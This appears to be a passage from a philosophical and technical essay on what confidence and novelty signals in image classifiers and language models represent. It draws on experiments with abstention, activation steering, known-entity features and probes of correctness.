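Novelty scores measure how far an image is from the training data. Many use the network's features, the numbers in the layer just before its output. A common one is based on the Mahalanobis distance:

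s(x) = −minₖ (e(x) − μₖ) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μₖ)ᵀ

Here e(x) is the list of features for image x, μₖ is the average list for class k, and Σ (no longer a sum) is a table of how the features vary together. The formula finds the nearest class average and measures its distance from the image relative to the usual variation. Suppose an image is 2 units from that average in a feature with a standard deviation of 1, and 3 units away in an unrelated feature with a standard deviation of 3. Its score is −(2²/1² + 3²/3²) = −5.

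The formula for the Mahalanobis score doesn't depend on whether the classifier's answer is right, which favours the view that the score represents familiarity rather than correctness. But an image can be unlike the training images and still produce similar features. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, and their features overlapped. In random pairs of a dog and a familiar image, the score ranked the dog as less familiar only 54 per cent of the time. The score was often wrong about dogs if it represents an image's resemblance to the training images, but right if it represents only distance between features. Feature distance is therefore a rival to familiarity as an account of what the score represents, just as the margin is a rival to correctness.

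### Unfamiliar and right, familiar and wrong

Researchers often present novelty scores as a way to prevent mistakes. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers tested whether these scores detected images from a new source, not whether they detected the classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier has learned to distinguish apes from bears. It may correctly label an ape of a species missing from its training set, or mistake an ape of a familiar species for a bear. A perfect novelty score would reject the first image and accept the second, whereas a perfect correctness score would do the opposite.

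Jaeger and colleagues tested both kinds of score by the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage. These are the results for vision transformers, a type of neural network, trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes:

| Test images | Softmax score | Mahalanobis score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same source as the training images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New kinds of thing within known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
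| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The second row resembles the unfamiliar ape, since the images are new but still have right answers. There the novelty score's error rate was more than twice as high. It had the advantage only on two sets of new classes, where every answer to a new image is wrong and so familiarity and correctness largely coincide. (For new classes, the benchmark leaves out the classifier's mistakes on familiar images.)

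ConfidNet's results were mixed, although its target is closely related to correctness. With a different type of network, its error rate was 0.5 per cent on tissue images from hospitals, compared with 1.0 per cent for the softmax score. On wildlife camera photographs, it was 14.3 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent for softmax. Corbière and colleagues had originally found that ConfidNet beat its rivals in every setting, including a dropout method that averages many runs of a network with random parts switched off. Jaeger and colleagues explain that training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate, which the original measure did not count. No method in their benchmark beat simple softmax scores across all the tests. A target can therefore favour a particular content for a signal without making the signal especially accurate about it.

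In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares, 2025), simple probability scores detected mistakes best in both types of network tested. In one type, scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the test images grew less like the training images.

The clearest separation comes from Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, who applied 21 scores to 56 versions of one network, each trained differently. They report detailed results for the softmax score, a score based on distance to the nearest training images, and GRAM, which compares statistics of the activity in many layers with those from training. The figures show how often each score ranked the first image in a random pair above the second:

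| Pair of images | Softmax | Nearest images | GRAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar and right, familiar and wrong | 84.8% | 63.2% | 50.0% |
| Familiar and right, novel | 90.7% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| Familiar and wrong, novel | 67.7% | 84.0% | 89.7% |

GRAM detects novelty well, but among familiar images it does no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The softmax score separates right answers from wrong ones well, but is much worse at telling familiar images that the classifier got wrong from novel images. That would be a weakness if the score were a familiarity signal. But the novel images belonged to none of the classifier's classes, so its answers were wrong for both kinds of image in the last row, and a correctness signal need not rank one kind above the other.

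The softmax score is also an imperfect guide to correctness. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on images from new classes, using a threshold that 95 per cent of familiar images passed. With softmax and similar scores, an average of more than 60 per cent of the new images also passed, although the networks had classified all of them wrongly.

Gogulapati's experiment focuses on familiar images that the network misclassified. The test set contained 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs from the same source as the training images, and the network got 708 wrong, most often by confusing cats with dogs. The novelty score measured an image's distance from the average of correctly classified images in the predicted class. It ranked a right answer above a wrong one in 82 per cent of pairs, compared with 92 per cent for the softmax score. Among the 5,000 images that each score ranked highest, the network had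 misclassified 8 for the softmax score and 48 for the novelty score. The study used only one network and a simple distance measure, and a better measure might narrow the gap. The results still show that a novelty score can help predict correctness even when every image comes from a familiar source.

### Accurate in training, wrong in the laboratory

A signal trained to predict correctness can still make systematic errors. People tend to be more confident when an image has high contrast and a lot of visual noise than when it has little of either, even if they are equally accurate in both conditions. Some researchers took this bias as a sign that people use a crude shortcut, basing confidence on the evidence for their choice and neglecting the evidence against it.

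Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, reproduced a confidence bias in neural networks. Each network learned to classify images and to predict whether its own answer was right, with a target of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The training images varied in both contrast and noise. The researchers then tested the networks in two conditions, one with high contrast and high noise and the other with low contrast and low noise, chosen so that accuracy was equal. Confidence was higher in the high-contrast, high-noise condition.

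They then trained other networks on handwritten digits with different mixtures of contrast and noise:

| Training images | Extra confidence at high contrast and high noise |
| --- | --- |
| Contrast and noise both vary | 0.05 |
| Only contrast varies | 0.27 |
| Only noise varies | below zero |
| Contrast and noise keep a fixed ratio | no detectable difference |

When only contrast varied in training, high contrast predicted a correct answer very reliably. The networks learned to rely on it, but in the test the added noise cancelled the advantage. When only noise varied, they learned that noisy images led to mistakes, which produced the opposite bias. For each type of test, confidence separated right from wrong answers best in the networks trained on that type. A model that calculated the chance of being right from the statistics of the training images also fitted the standard networks better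 than the shortcut explanation did.

If the confidence output represents the chance of being right, some of the test scores were false. Accuracy was the same in both conditions but the average scores differed by 0.27, so at least one average must be wrong by 0.135 or more. Nothing in the network had broken, and it was still doing what had worked in training, but the test conditions were not Normal in Millikan's sense.

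On a producer-based theory like Neander's, the networks trained with varying contrast could instead have learned to represent contrast, which they estimated correctly in the test. The networks trained with varying noise would then have to represent something else, even though all the networks learned from the same correctness labels. As with the margin head, the drawback is that the theory would count confidence as accurate even when it didn't match the chance of being right.

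In another of Webb and colleagues' experiments, networks used the signal to decide whether to answer. They learned from rewards to judge the orientation of a pattern, and could opt out for a small, certain reward. They also opted out less often when contrast and noise were both high, although they were no more likely to be right. As with the monkeys that declined tests, opting out was the better choice when the answer would probably have been wrong, so on a consumer-based theory the opt-out signal misrepresented the network's chance of being right.

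The explanation of the human bias is still disputed. Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, show that the bias can be rational if people consider more possible answers than the experimenter assumes. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* questions whether confidence involves such a bias at all, because models that include it usually fit the data worse than some newer models. This dispute does not affect the point about the networks, because the researchers knew exactly how they had trained them.

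Image classifiers make errors similar to those seen in psychology experiments. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested classifiers that abstain when unsure, using data that differed from their training data, including tissue images from a different hospital system. The classifiers became more confidently wrong as the data shifted further.

### Connecting a novelty score to a gate

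Suppose engineers build a distance score to find unfamiliar images, and later connect it to a gate without changing it. Gogulapati's figures show why they might keep the gate. With 1 point for a right answer and −4 for a wrong one, as in the worked system, answering all 10,000 images would earn 9,292 − (4 × 708) = 6,460 points. Answering only the 9,000 images with the smallest distances would let through 461 mistakes and earn 6,695, so a gate that used only the distance score would be better than no gate. The softmax score would do much better, with 283 mistakes and 7,585 points.

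Connecting the gate does not change what the score correlates with or what in an image affects it. On a correlational theory, and on a producer-based theory like Neander's, the score is therefore still a signal of familiarity or of distances between features, and the engineers have only found a new use for it. On these theories, they would be wrong to count the 461 mistakes as errors of the score, because avoiding those mistakes was never its function.

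Millikan's theory gives the same result at first. But once the gate's successes help to explain why the engineers keep the score, the gate gives the signal a second content, as the labeller does in the worked system. A small distance then also means, for the gate, that the answer is correct. On that reading, the score was false for the gate in all 461 cases, even if all the images were familiar.

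On Shea's theory, the distance can represent correctness as soon as the engineers connect the gate, if the gate uses only the distance and the whole system is robust enough to have a task function. If a further step combines the distance with other evidence, the distance could still represent familiarity, and only the combined score would represent correctness.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, built a system with such a further step. Theirs measures how far an image is from training images that the classifier placed correctly in the predicted class, after removing the main directions in which features vary. It converts this distance and the softmax score into percentiles, s₁ for the distance and s₂ for the softmax score, with higher values for more typical or more confident cases. It then combines them:

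S = w ln s₂ + (1 − w) ln s₁

They chose the weight w that best separated right answers from wrong ones on validation images. The combined score matched or improved on the softmax score in 382 of 385 tests with shifted images. The gains were sometimes small, at 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points for two versions of one network, because the softmax score already contains much of the information that a distance provides about correctness. In Gogulapati's experiment, adding a simpler distance by a different method made the ranking worse.

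Shin and Kim modified an old score to separate right answers from wrong ones. They used only correctly classified images for comparison, measured distance within the predicted class and tuned the weight. Explaining why the combined score has its present form therefore requires mentioning correctness, which is good evidence that its function is to detect correct answers. Its distance component still responds to how typical an image is of the predicted class, and on Shea's theory that component could represent just that.

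Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, argue that it is hard to detect both novel images and mistakes on familiar ones with a single score. They use a novelty score and a confidence score, each with its own threshold, and accept an answer only if it passes both. The novelty score helped considerably with images very unlike the training data, but little with images that looked similar to it.

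The evaluation counts every accepted novel image as an error, but this doesn't settle whether the novelty score is about familiarity or correctness. The novel images belong to none of the classifier's classes, so releasing an answer about one is a mistake on either reading. The unfamiliar ape with a correct label would distinguish the two readings. If the engineers would want that answer released, the gate is supposed to release correct answers, and on a consumer-based theory a score that blocks this one has misrepresented the case. If they want a person to check every unfamiliar animal, even when the classifier is right, the gate is supposed to release answers only for familiar images, and the score was accurate.

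## Language models that decline to answer

An image classifier can abstain only if engineers give it a way to, such as a gate. A chat model can decline a question the same way it answers one, by generating words such as "I don't know", so engineers don't have to connect a confidence signal to anything. Before we ask what the signal in such a model is about, we need evidence that the model has one and that the signal affects whether the model answers.

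The most detailed evidence comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who modelled their experiment on the studies in which animals are allowed to decline a test.

### An experiment in four phases

The researchers took 1,000 hard factual questions and gave each one four possible answers, one of them correct. They tested four language models from different companies: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

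In the first phase, the model had to pick one of the four answers, and the researchers measured its confidence in two ways. Output confidence was the probability the model gave its chosen answer, corrected for overconfidence by dividing the model's scores by a constant before softmax converted them into probabilities. This correction evens out the probabilities without changing which answer is most probable. To measure stated confidence, the researchers showed the model the question and its answer in a separate run and asked it to choose one of ten descriptions, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

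In the second phase, the model saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In the third, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activity while it made this choice. In the fourth, they told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Both confidence measures came from the first phase, so the option to abstain could not have influenced them.

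GPT-4o answered 63.7 per cent of the questions correctly when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6 per cent of them, and 69.1 per cent of its remaining answers were right. The researchers fitted a logistic model to these choices. With output confidence C as the only predictor, it is

P(abstain) = σ(2.75 − 4.87C)

where σ is the function that a simple confidence head uses to produce a number between 0 and 1. The chance of abstaining is about 69 per cent when C is 0.4 and 16 per cent when C is 0.9.

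These coefficients imply that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 2.75/4.87, or 0.56. The paper puts this threshold at about 0.77, using a fit that also accounts for question difficulty. Difficulty had little effect on GPT-4o's choices and should not shift the threshold that much, so the exact threshold is less certain than the effect of confidence.

A model could also abstain by following a cruder rule, such as declining hard questions or questions on certain topics. The researchers therefore added other predictors: how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs, how easily a search of Wikipedia found relevant text, and a numerical summary of the question's wording and subject. Confidence still had the largest effect, roughly ten times that of any other predictor. A rise of one standard deviation in confidence cut the odds of abstaining by about 63 per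 cent. But confidence alone accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in abstention, by a standard measure of fit.

The fourth phase bears on whether the signal has graded content, because varying the threshold gives the model a use for the whole scale. GPT-4o combined its confidence with the threshold it was given, and the two had similar effects on its choices, but it did not combine them accurately. At a confidence of 80 per cent, it should have abstained only when the threshold was above 80, yet it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46. DeepSeek came much closer, abstaining half the time at a threshold of about 76. These results suggest that the models use a graded signal, but are weaker evidence that its values represent exact probabilities.

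### Changing the signal

To test whether internal activity causes abstention, the researchers chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly in the second phase. For 25 of them, Gemma's answer was much more probable than abstaining, and for the other 25 the two probabilities were closer. The researchers averaged Gemma's activity at the last token of the prompt for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They then added a small multiple of this difference to Gemma's activity on 500 new questions, or subtracted it, a technique called activation steering.

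Gemma normally abstained on about 28 per cent of these questions. Steering the activity towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5 per cent, and steering it towards high confidence lowered the rate to 7 per cent. Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2 per cent when steered towards low confidence and 53.7 per cent when steered towards high confidence.

The researchers also used mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect among its possible routes. They attributed 67 per cent of the effect of steering to a shift of probability from abstention to the four answers, and 26 per cent to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence. They concluded that steering worked mainly by changing confidence.

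The figures support this conclusion less strongly than they appear to. Gemma always picked the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when abstention was more probable than every answer. A shift of probability away from abstention is therefore almost the same as a lower rate of abstention, and would occur even if steering acted on a general reluctance to answer. The steering direction also came from comparing the probability of answering with the probability of abstaining. The experiment shows that this activity controls abstention, but the evidence that it is a confidence signal comes mostly from the first two phases, where confidence measured without an option to abstain predicted later choices.

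### Less accurate but still predictive

The two measures of confidence differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. The usual statistic for this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. The last two columns of the table show how much each measure improved the prediction of abstention in the second phase when the researchers added it to a model that already contained the other measure and the alternative predictors. A value of 0 means no improvement, and 1 would be a perfect prediction.

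| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, output | Gain from adding stated | Gain from adding output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.035 | 0.031 |

Stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones in three of the four models, yet it helped to predict abstention in all of them. For Gemma, it added twice as much to the prediction as output confidence did. Abstention cannot have depended on the stated rating, because the model produced that rating in a separate run. More likely, both depend on internal activity that output confidence only partly captures.

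The researchers looked for this activity in Gemma at the last token before its answer, using probes, which are simple models trained to estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in stated confidence and 58 per cent of the variation in output confidence. Neither measure added much information to what the activity already contained.

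The same activity separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. The researchers then removed everything in this estimate of correctness that the two confidence measures could account for. The remainder predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, which is essentially chance. So Gemma's decision to abstain does not seem to be affected by any further, hidden indication of whether it is right.

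After the researchers controlled for both confidence measures, Gemma's activity still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. This suggests that something else affects the decision to abstain, or at least accompanies whatever does. Question difficulty, subject matter and the full set of answer probabilities explained little of this remaining predictive power, and the researchers leave open what does explain it.

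The gap in accuracy between stated and output confidence also depends on the test. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.74 for Gemma's stated confidence and 0.76 for its token probabilities on TriviaQA, a set of easier general-knowledge questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the method of comparison can change which measure looks better, even for the same answers. Stated confidence is therefore not always a poor guide to correctness, although it was on the questions in the abstention experiment.

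### Can a signal be about correctness if it tracks it badly?

The AUROC of 0.51 is evidence against a second correctness signal that bypasses confidence. It doesn't show that abstention is unrelated to correctness, because if confidence is how Gemma represents its chance of being right, removing everything that confidence can explain should leave nothing that predicts correctness. The result is neutral about what the confidence signal represents.

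The AUROC of 0.59 is a more serious challenge. If a signal represents whatever it correlates with most closely, a signal that tracks correctness this poorly probably represents something else. On Millikan's theory, a confidence signal can represent correctness even if it detects it poorly, like the beaver's danger signal, but only if correctness explains why the behaviour that depends on the signal was kept.

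GPT-4o's results show how small that benefit may be. With 1 point for a right answer and −4 for a wrong one, as in the worked system, GPT-4o would score −815 if it answered all 1,000 questions. When it could abstain, it gave 300 right answers and 134 wrong ones, for a score of 300 − (4 × 134) = −236. That is 579 points higher, but answering 434 questions chosen at random would score about −354. Choosing which questions to answer added only about 118 points, and the other 461 came from answering fewer questions. In the worked system, choosing the right cases supplied most of the gain.

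GPT-4o was not given these penalties, and a different scoring rule would produce different numbers. Still, these numbers show why a rise in accuracy after a model learns to abstain is limited evidence about what its confidence signal represents. If developers rewarded a model mainly for answering less, training could preserve a signal that made it cautious even if that signal was not very sensitive to whether its answers were right.

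The prompt in the second phase included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, and an instruction to abstain if none was clearly correct. Choosing to abstain might therefore also be interpreted as representing that none of the options is correct, which would be a first-order content, about the options and the world. Every question did have a correct option, so all 566 of GPT-4o's abstentions would then be false. If abstaining instead represented that the model's own answer would be wrong, roughly 340 of the abstentions were false, assuming that GPT-4o did equally well in both phases on the questions it answered.

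### Why the models learned to abstain

The content therefore depends partly on how developers trained the models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training examples that encourage hedging and refusals, which Gemma's developers included to reduce made-up answers. They found that these examples improved the model's scores on tests of factual accuracy without harming its other results. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports the same about the previous generation.

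This gives the correctness reading some support. If developers kept the examples because they improved factual accuracy, then the effect of refusals on correctness helps to explain why the model still refuses, just as the engineers' tests explained why they kept the gate's threshold. But the finding concerns the examples as a whole and does not show which questions were paired with refusals, which could matter. Developers might have chosen questions that Gemma itself got wrong, questions about obscure subjects, or questions that no one could answer.

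Gemma 3 also learned partly by imitating a larger model. If it copied that model's refusals, the training would have rewarded it for declining questions that the larger model could not answer. A smaller model usually knows less, so Gemma would then answer too many questions. Whether a refusal counted as correct in training would also have depended on the larger model's knowledge rather than Gemma's.

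*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a clearer case. Meta's developers took passages from the model's training text, had the model write a factual question about each one, and sampled several of its answers. When the answers were consistently informative but incorrect, they trained the model to refuse that question. They chose these questions because the model answered them incorrectly. Many of the questions may also have been about unfamiliar subjects, but unfamiliarity explains the choice only through the model's tendency to be wrong about such subjects, so it does not meet the standard of unmediated explanation.

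Even here, the content may be "the model usually gets this question wrong" rather than "this answer is wrong". The developers selected questions by looking at several answers, and the refusal replaces an answer that the model has not yet given. The model's unreliability on the question explains the training, and the model can be unreliable on a question even if its next answer would be right.

The best evidence about training and the best evidence about abstention concern different models. Kumaran and colleagues also tested a Llama 3.1 model, but left it out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4 per cent of the questions. They say it is still unclear whether the other four models' abstention policies come from their training objectives, from training on human feedback or from something else. The correctness reading is well supported for a model trained as Llama was, if its refusals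 depend on an internal confidence signal. For Gemma 3, the reading is plausible but unproven.

### Features that respond to known names

Other research starts with activity inside the network that responds to particular names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They asked two sizes of Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

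Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The best "unknown" feature responded to Wilson Brown, an invented player, to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The same features distinguished known from unknown names across all four kinds of name.

The researchers then changed these features in the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time, and could make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the network's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly and could lead the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in a Llama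 model.

The features' history matters for what they represent. Ferrando and colleagues found them with tools trained on the base model, which had not yet learned to refuse, so refusal training seems to have given an existing signal a new use. The features already affected attention heads in the base model. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and some of them fetch facts associated with a name. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, and strengthening the "known" feature made them attend more.

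The signal thus has two consumers, like Low in the worked system after the engineers added a labeller. The attention heads can fetch facts successfully if the network has stored some about the name. Refusing is the right response if the model cannot answer the question. The same activity could therefore represent, for the attention heads, that there are facts to fetch and, for the refusal mechanism, that the model can answer.

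Neither content is quite the same as familiarity. A name might be familiar because it appears often in lists, even though the network has stored nothing useful about it. The experiment can't separate familiarity from stored knowledge, because the names that appear most often in a model's training data tend to be those it has stored facts about.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that separate the chat model's right answers from its wrong ones. The best one had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature is active on sentences about things that are undisclosed or still under investigation. A feature that accompanies the model's mistakes may therefore represent that something is unknown, rather than anything about the model's own answer.

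### A familiar name and a missing fact

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how features of this kind lead to refusals in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the network with a more interpretable approximation, used it to map which features influence which, and tested the map by changing features in the original network.

According to their map, the model refuses by default because a group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever a user asks the assistant something. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress this group, and the model replies that he plays basketball. Nothing suppresses it for Michael Batkin, an unknown name, so the model says that it can't find a record of him.

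Strengthening the "known" features in the Batkin case made the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them in the Jordan case sometimes led it to answer with a word such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make it refuse the question about Jordan. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

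The most informative case is a mistake the model made without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study. In the Karpathy case, several of the "known" features were weakly active and suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers weakened the "known" features enough, the model declined to answer.

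In the Karpathy case, these features can be read as falsely representing "I can answer" or as truly representing "I have met this name". Both readings fit what the features respond to, so the choice between them depends on the function of suppressing a refusal. Suppression is useful when the model can answer correctly and harmful when it can't. A familiar name helps only because models can usually answer questions about familiar names. If training kept the connection between the features and suppression for that reason, then the signal, as the refusal mechanism uses it, means "I can answer", and in this case it was false.

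On Shea's theory, earlier stages of processing can have contents of their own, so a feature for the name alone could still have been accurate. If one feature registers a familiar name and a later one combines this with the fact requested, only the later feature was wrong about Karpathy. The map fits this picture because it contains features for both known names and known answers, but Lindsey and colleagues found several of each active and did not separate their roles. With either one stage or two, something in the model falsely represented that the model could answer. The remedy may differ, since a model with two stages needs a better check on the particular fact but no change to how it recognizes names.

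If Anthropic's developers had instead trained the model to refuse only when a name was obscure, whatever it knew about the person, it would have followed its training correctly when it answered the question about Karpathy. Lindsey and colleagues describe the training as a way to stop the model guessing when it lacks the information. This favours the view that the model was trained to refuse whenever it lacked the information, even if the name was well known, though they do not describe the training examples.

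A model can also make the opposite mistake and answer confidently about a name it does not know. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) proposes an explanation. For some kinds of fact, a simple formula can turn the network's representation of a name into a plausible answer, even if the name is invented. The ease of producing an answer may then hide the gap in the model's knowledge. If so, a signal based on that ease would be a poor guide to whether answers about these facts are correct.

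*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) compared famous names with invented ones and found that a probe could separate the two almost perfectly, even in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Yet the models in its main experiment almost never declined to answer. On a correlation-based theory, the models' internal activity represents familiarity as well as any signal could. On a consumer-based theory, that activity can't mean "I can't answer" for a refusal mechanism that doesn't use it, although it may mean something else for the parts of the network that retrieve facts.

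A newer Google model, Gemma 4 12B, did refuse selectively with the same prompts. It declined in all five attempts for 7 of 42 famous athletes, 28 of 42 obscure real ones and 24 of 42 invented ones. The rates for obscure and invented athletes were similar, so refusals seem to depend on how much information the model has about a person rather than on whether the person exists.

### Judging an answer after giving it

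A model recognises a name before it answers, so that recognition can't show whether a particular answer is right. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found a later signal. When Gemma 3 27B answered a question and then rated its confidence, relevant activity appeared at the line break just after the answer. The model has not yet read the request for a rating at that point, so it must assess its answer without being asked to.

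In one test, researchers took the activity at the line break from an answer Gemma had rated low in confidence and inserted it after an answer it had rated high. Gemma's confidence rating fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swapping activity between two answers with similar ratings had no such effect. The activity also accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10 per cent for six measures based on token probabilities.

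This signal can't make a model decline a question before it has answered. Changing Gemma's activity just before the answer did not change its later ratings. In the multiple-choice experiment on abstention, however, activity before the answer did predict stated confidence, probably because the model had already read all the options and could assess them. "The model's confidence" may therefore refer to different states at different moments that share some information.

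In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues asked what else depends on the signal after the answer. Gemma answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, judged whether each answer was correct, and then answered again. It judged 98 per cent of its right answers correct, but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. Token probabilities did not predict which wrong answers it would reject (AUROC 0.48), but activity at the line break did (AUROC 0.96).

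The researchers tested whether the activity causes these judgements by replacing the answer's tokens with average values. This almost eliminated Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone recovered about 74 per cent of that ability. Removing the activity at the line break while leaving the answer intact had no effect, apparently because the answer's last token contains much the same information.

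The researchers call this second-order confidence because it comes from a separate assessment of the answer rather than from the process that chose it. The term describes how the signal arises, which does not settle whether the signal is a metarepresentation. A signal could be about the answer's correctness even if it came directly from the process that chose the answer, and a separate assessment could be about something simpler.

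Two other results are more useful for that question, because they suggest that the signal depends on the answer Gemma is judging and not only on the question it was asked. When the researchers showed Gemma wrong answers from elsewhere, it rejected them more reliably the less plausible they were. Familiarity with the question cannot explain this difference, since the question was equally familiar in each case. The activity at the line break also helped to predict whether Gemma would change a wrong answer, even after the researchers controlled for an estimate of whether Gemma generally knows the answer.

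The signal's uses also suggest that it represents the answer as wrong. Gemma changed 97 per cent of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only 27 per cent of the wrong answers it had approved. Rejecting an answer and replacing it are both useful only if the answer is wrong. If training kept these responses because they catch mistakes, the content "the answer is wrong" would explain why both are useful, whereas "the question is unfamiliar" would not directly explain either.

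The signal may also carry information about whether Gemma knows a better answer. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. Its stated confidence and other visible responses could not predict which replacements would succeed, but the activity at the line break predicted this with a modest AUROC of 0.61. No experiment has shown that Gemma uses this information to decide whether to try again. Unless it does, a consumer-based theory gives no reason to count "I know a better answer" as part of what the signal represents.

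## Probes and stated confidence

In the refusal experiments, something inside the model responds to the confidence signal. Researchers have found many other internal signals of likely correctness without showing that the model uses them. A probe detects such a signal in the network's activity, and people read the probe's output. The main consumers of confidence stated in words are also outside the model, although developers can train a model to state it accurately.

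### Reading correctness before the answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained language models to predict which questions they could answer, using an added head that output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, the training set included the question 20 times labeled "know" and 10 times labeled "don't know", so the best output for that question was about 0.67. On new trivia questions, the largest model's head separated the questions the model usually got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864.

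P(IK) also rose when the researchers put a relevant Wikipedia article before the question, although the training examples had contained no such articles. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, it went from 18 to 78 per cent. But training adjusted the whole network and not only the head, so the experiment was not a pure test of what the network already contained.

Later researchers left the network frozen and trained only a probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used activity at the last token of the prompt to predict whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. The AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used activity 48 tokens into a model's reasoning. For answers the model had not yet stated, a probe predicted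 correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. A language model fine-tuned to read the same text did better than the surface features, and the probe had no clear advantage over it across questions.

### Predicting oneself and predicting others

Questions that are hard for one model are often hard for others, so a score that predicts a model's success might reflect the difficulty of the question rather than anything about the model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of the same size trained on different text. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only A got right and 0.408 on questions that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.409 on the first group and 0.477 on the second. If both scores had measured the same general difficulty, both would have been higher on the same group. Instead, each was higher on the questions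 its own model got right, but only by about 0.06.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no advantage in having a model predict its own correctness. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly, and fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 72B to predict the same thing about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6 per cent of the time and Qwen's 78.2 per cent. These figures are weak evidence, because Llama answered about 78 per cent of the questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done about as well.

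They also trained a smaller model on the graded answers of eight models. It predicted each model's successes better than a version trained only on that model's record, raising the average AUROC by 0.041. This predictor receives the answer as well as the question, so it can also use its own knowledge of the subject. A separate model with more knowledge of the subject may therefore predict whether an answer is correct better than the model that gave it.

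In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether each of three models, with seven to nine billion parameters, would answer a question correctly. They compared predictions based on the model's own activity with predictions based on the other models' activity as they read the same question. Over all the questions, a model's own activity had no consistent advantage. But two models were either both right or both wrong in about 80 per cent of factual cases, so a sign that one would succeed was usually a sign that the other would too. The researchers therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

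Among those questions, a model's own activity was the better predictor for the factual ones, by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC averaged over the network's layers. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in later ones. This pattern would make sense if the advantage came from the model's success in retrieving a particular fact. There was no advantage for the mathematics questions.

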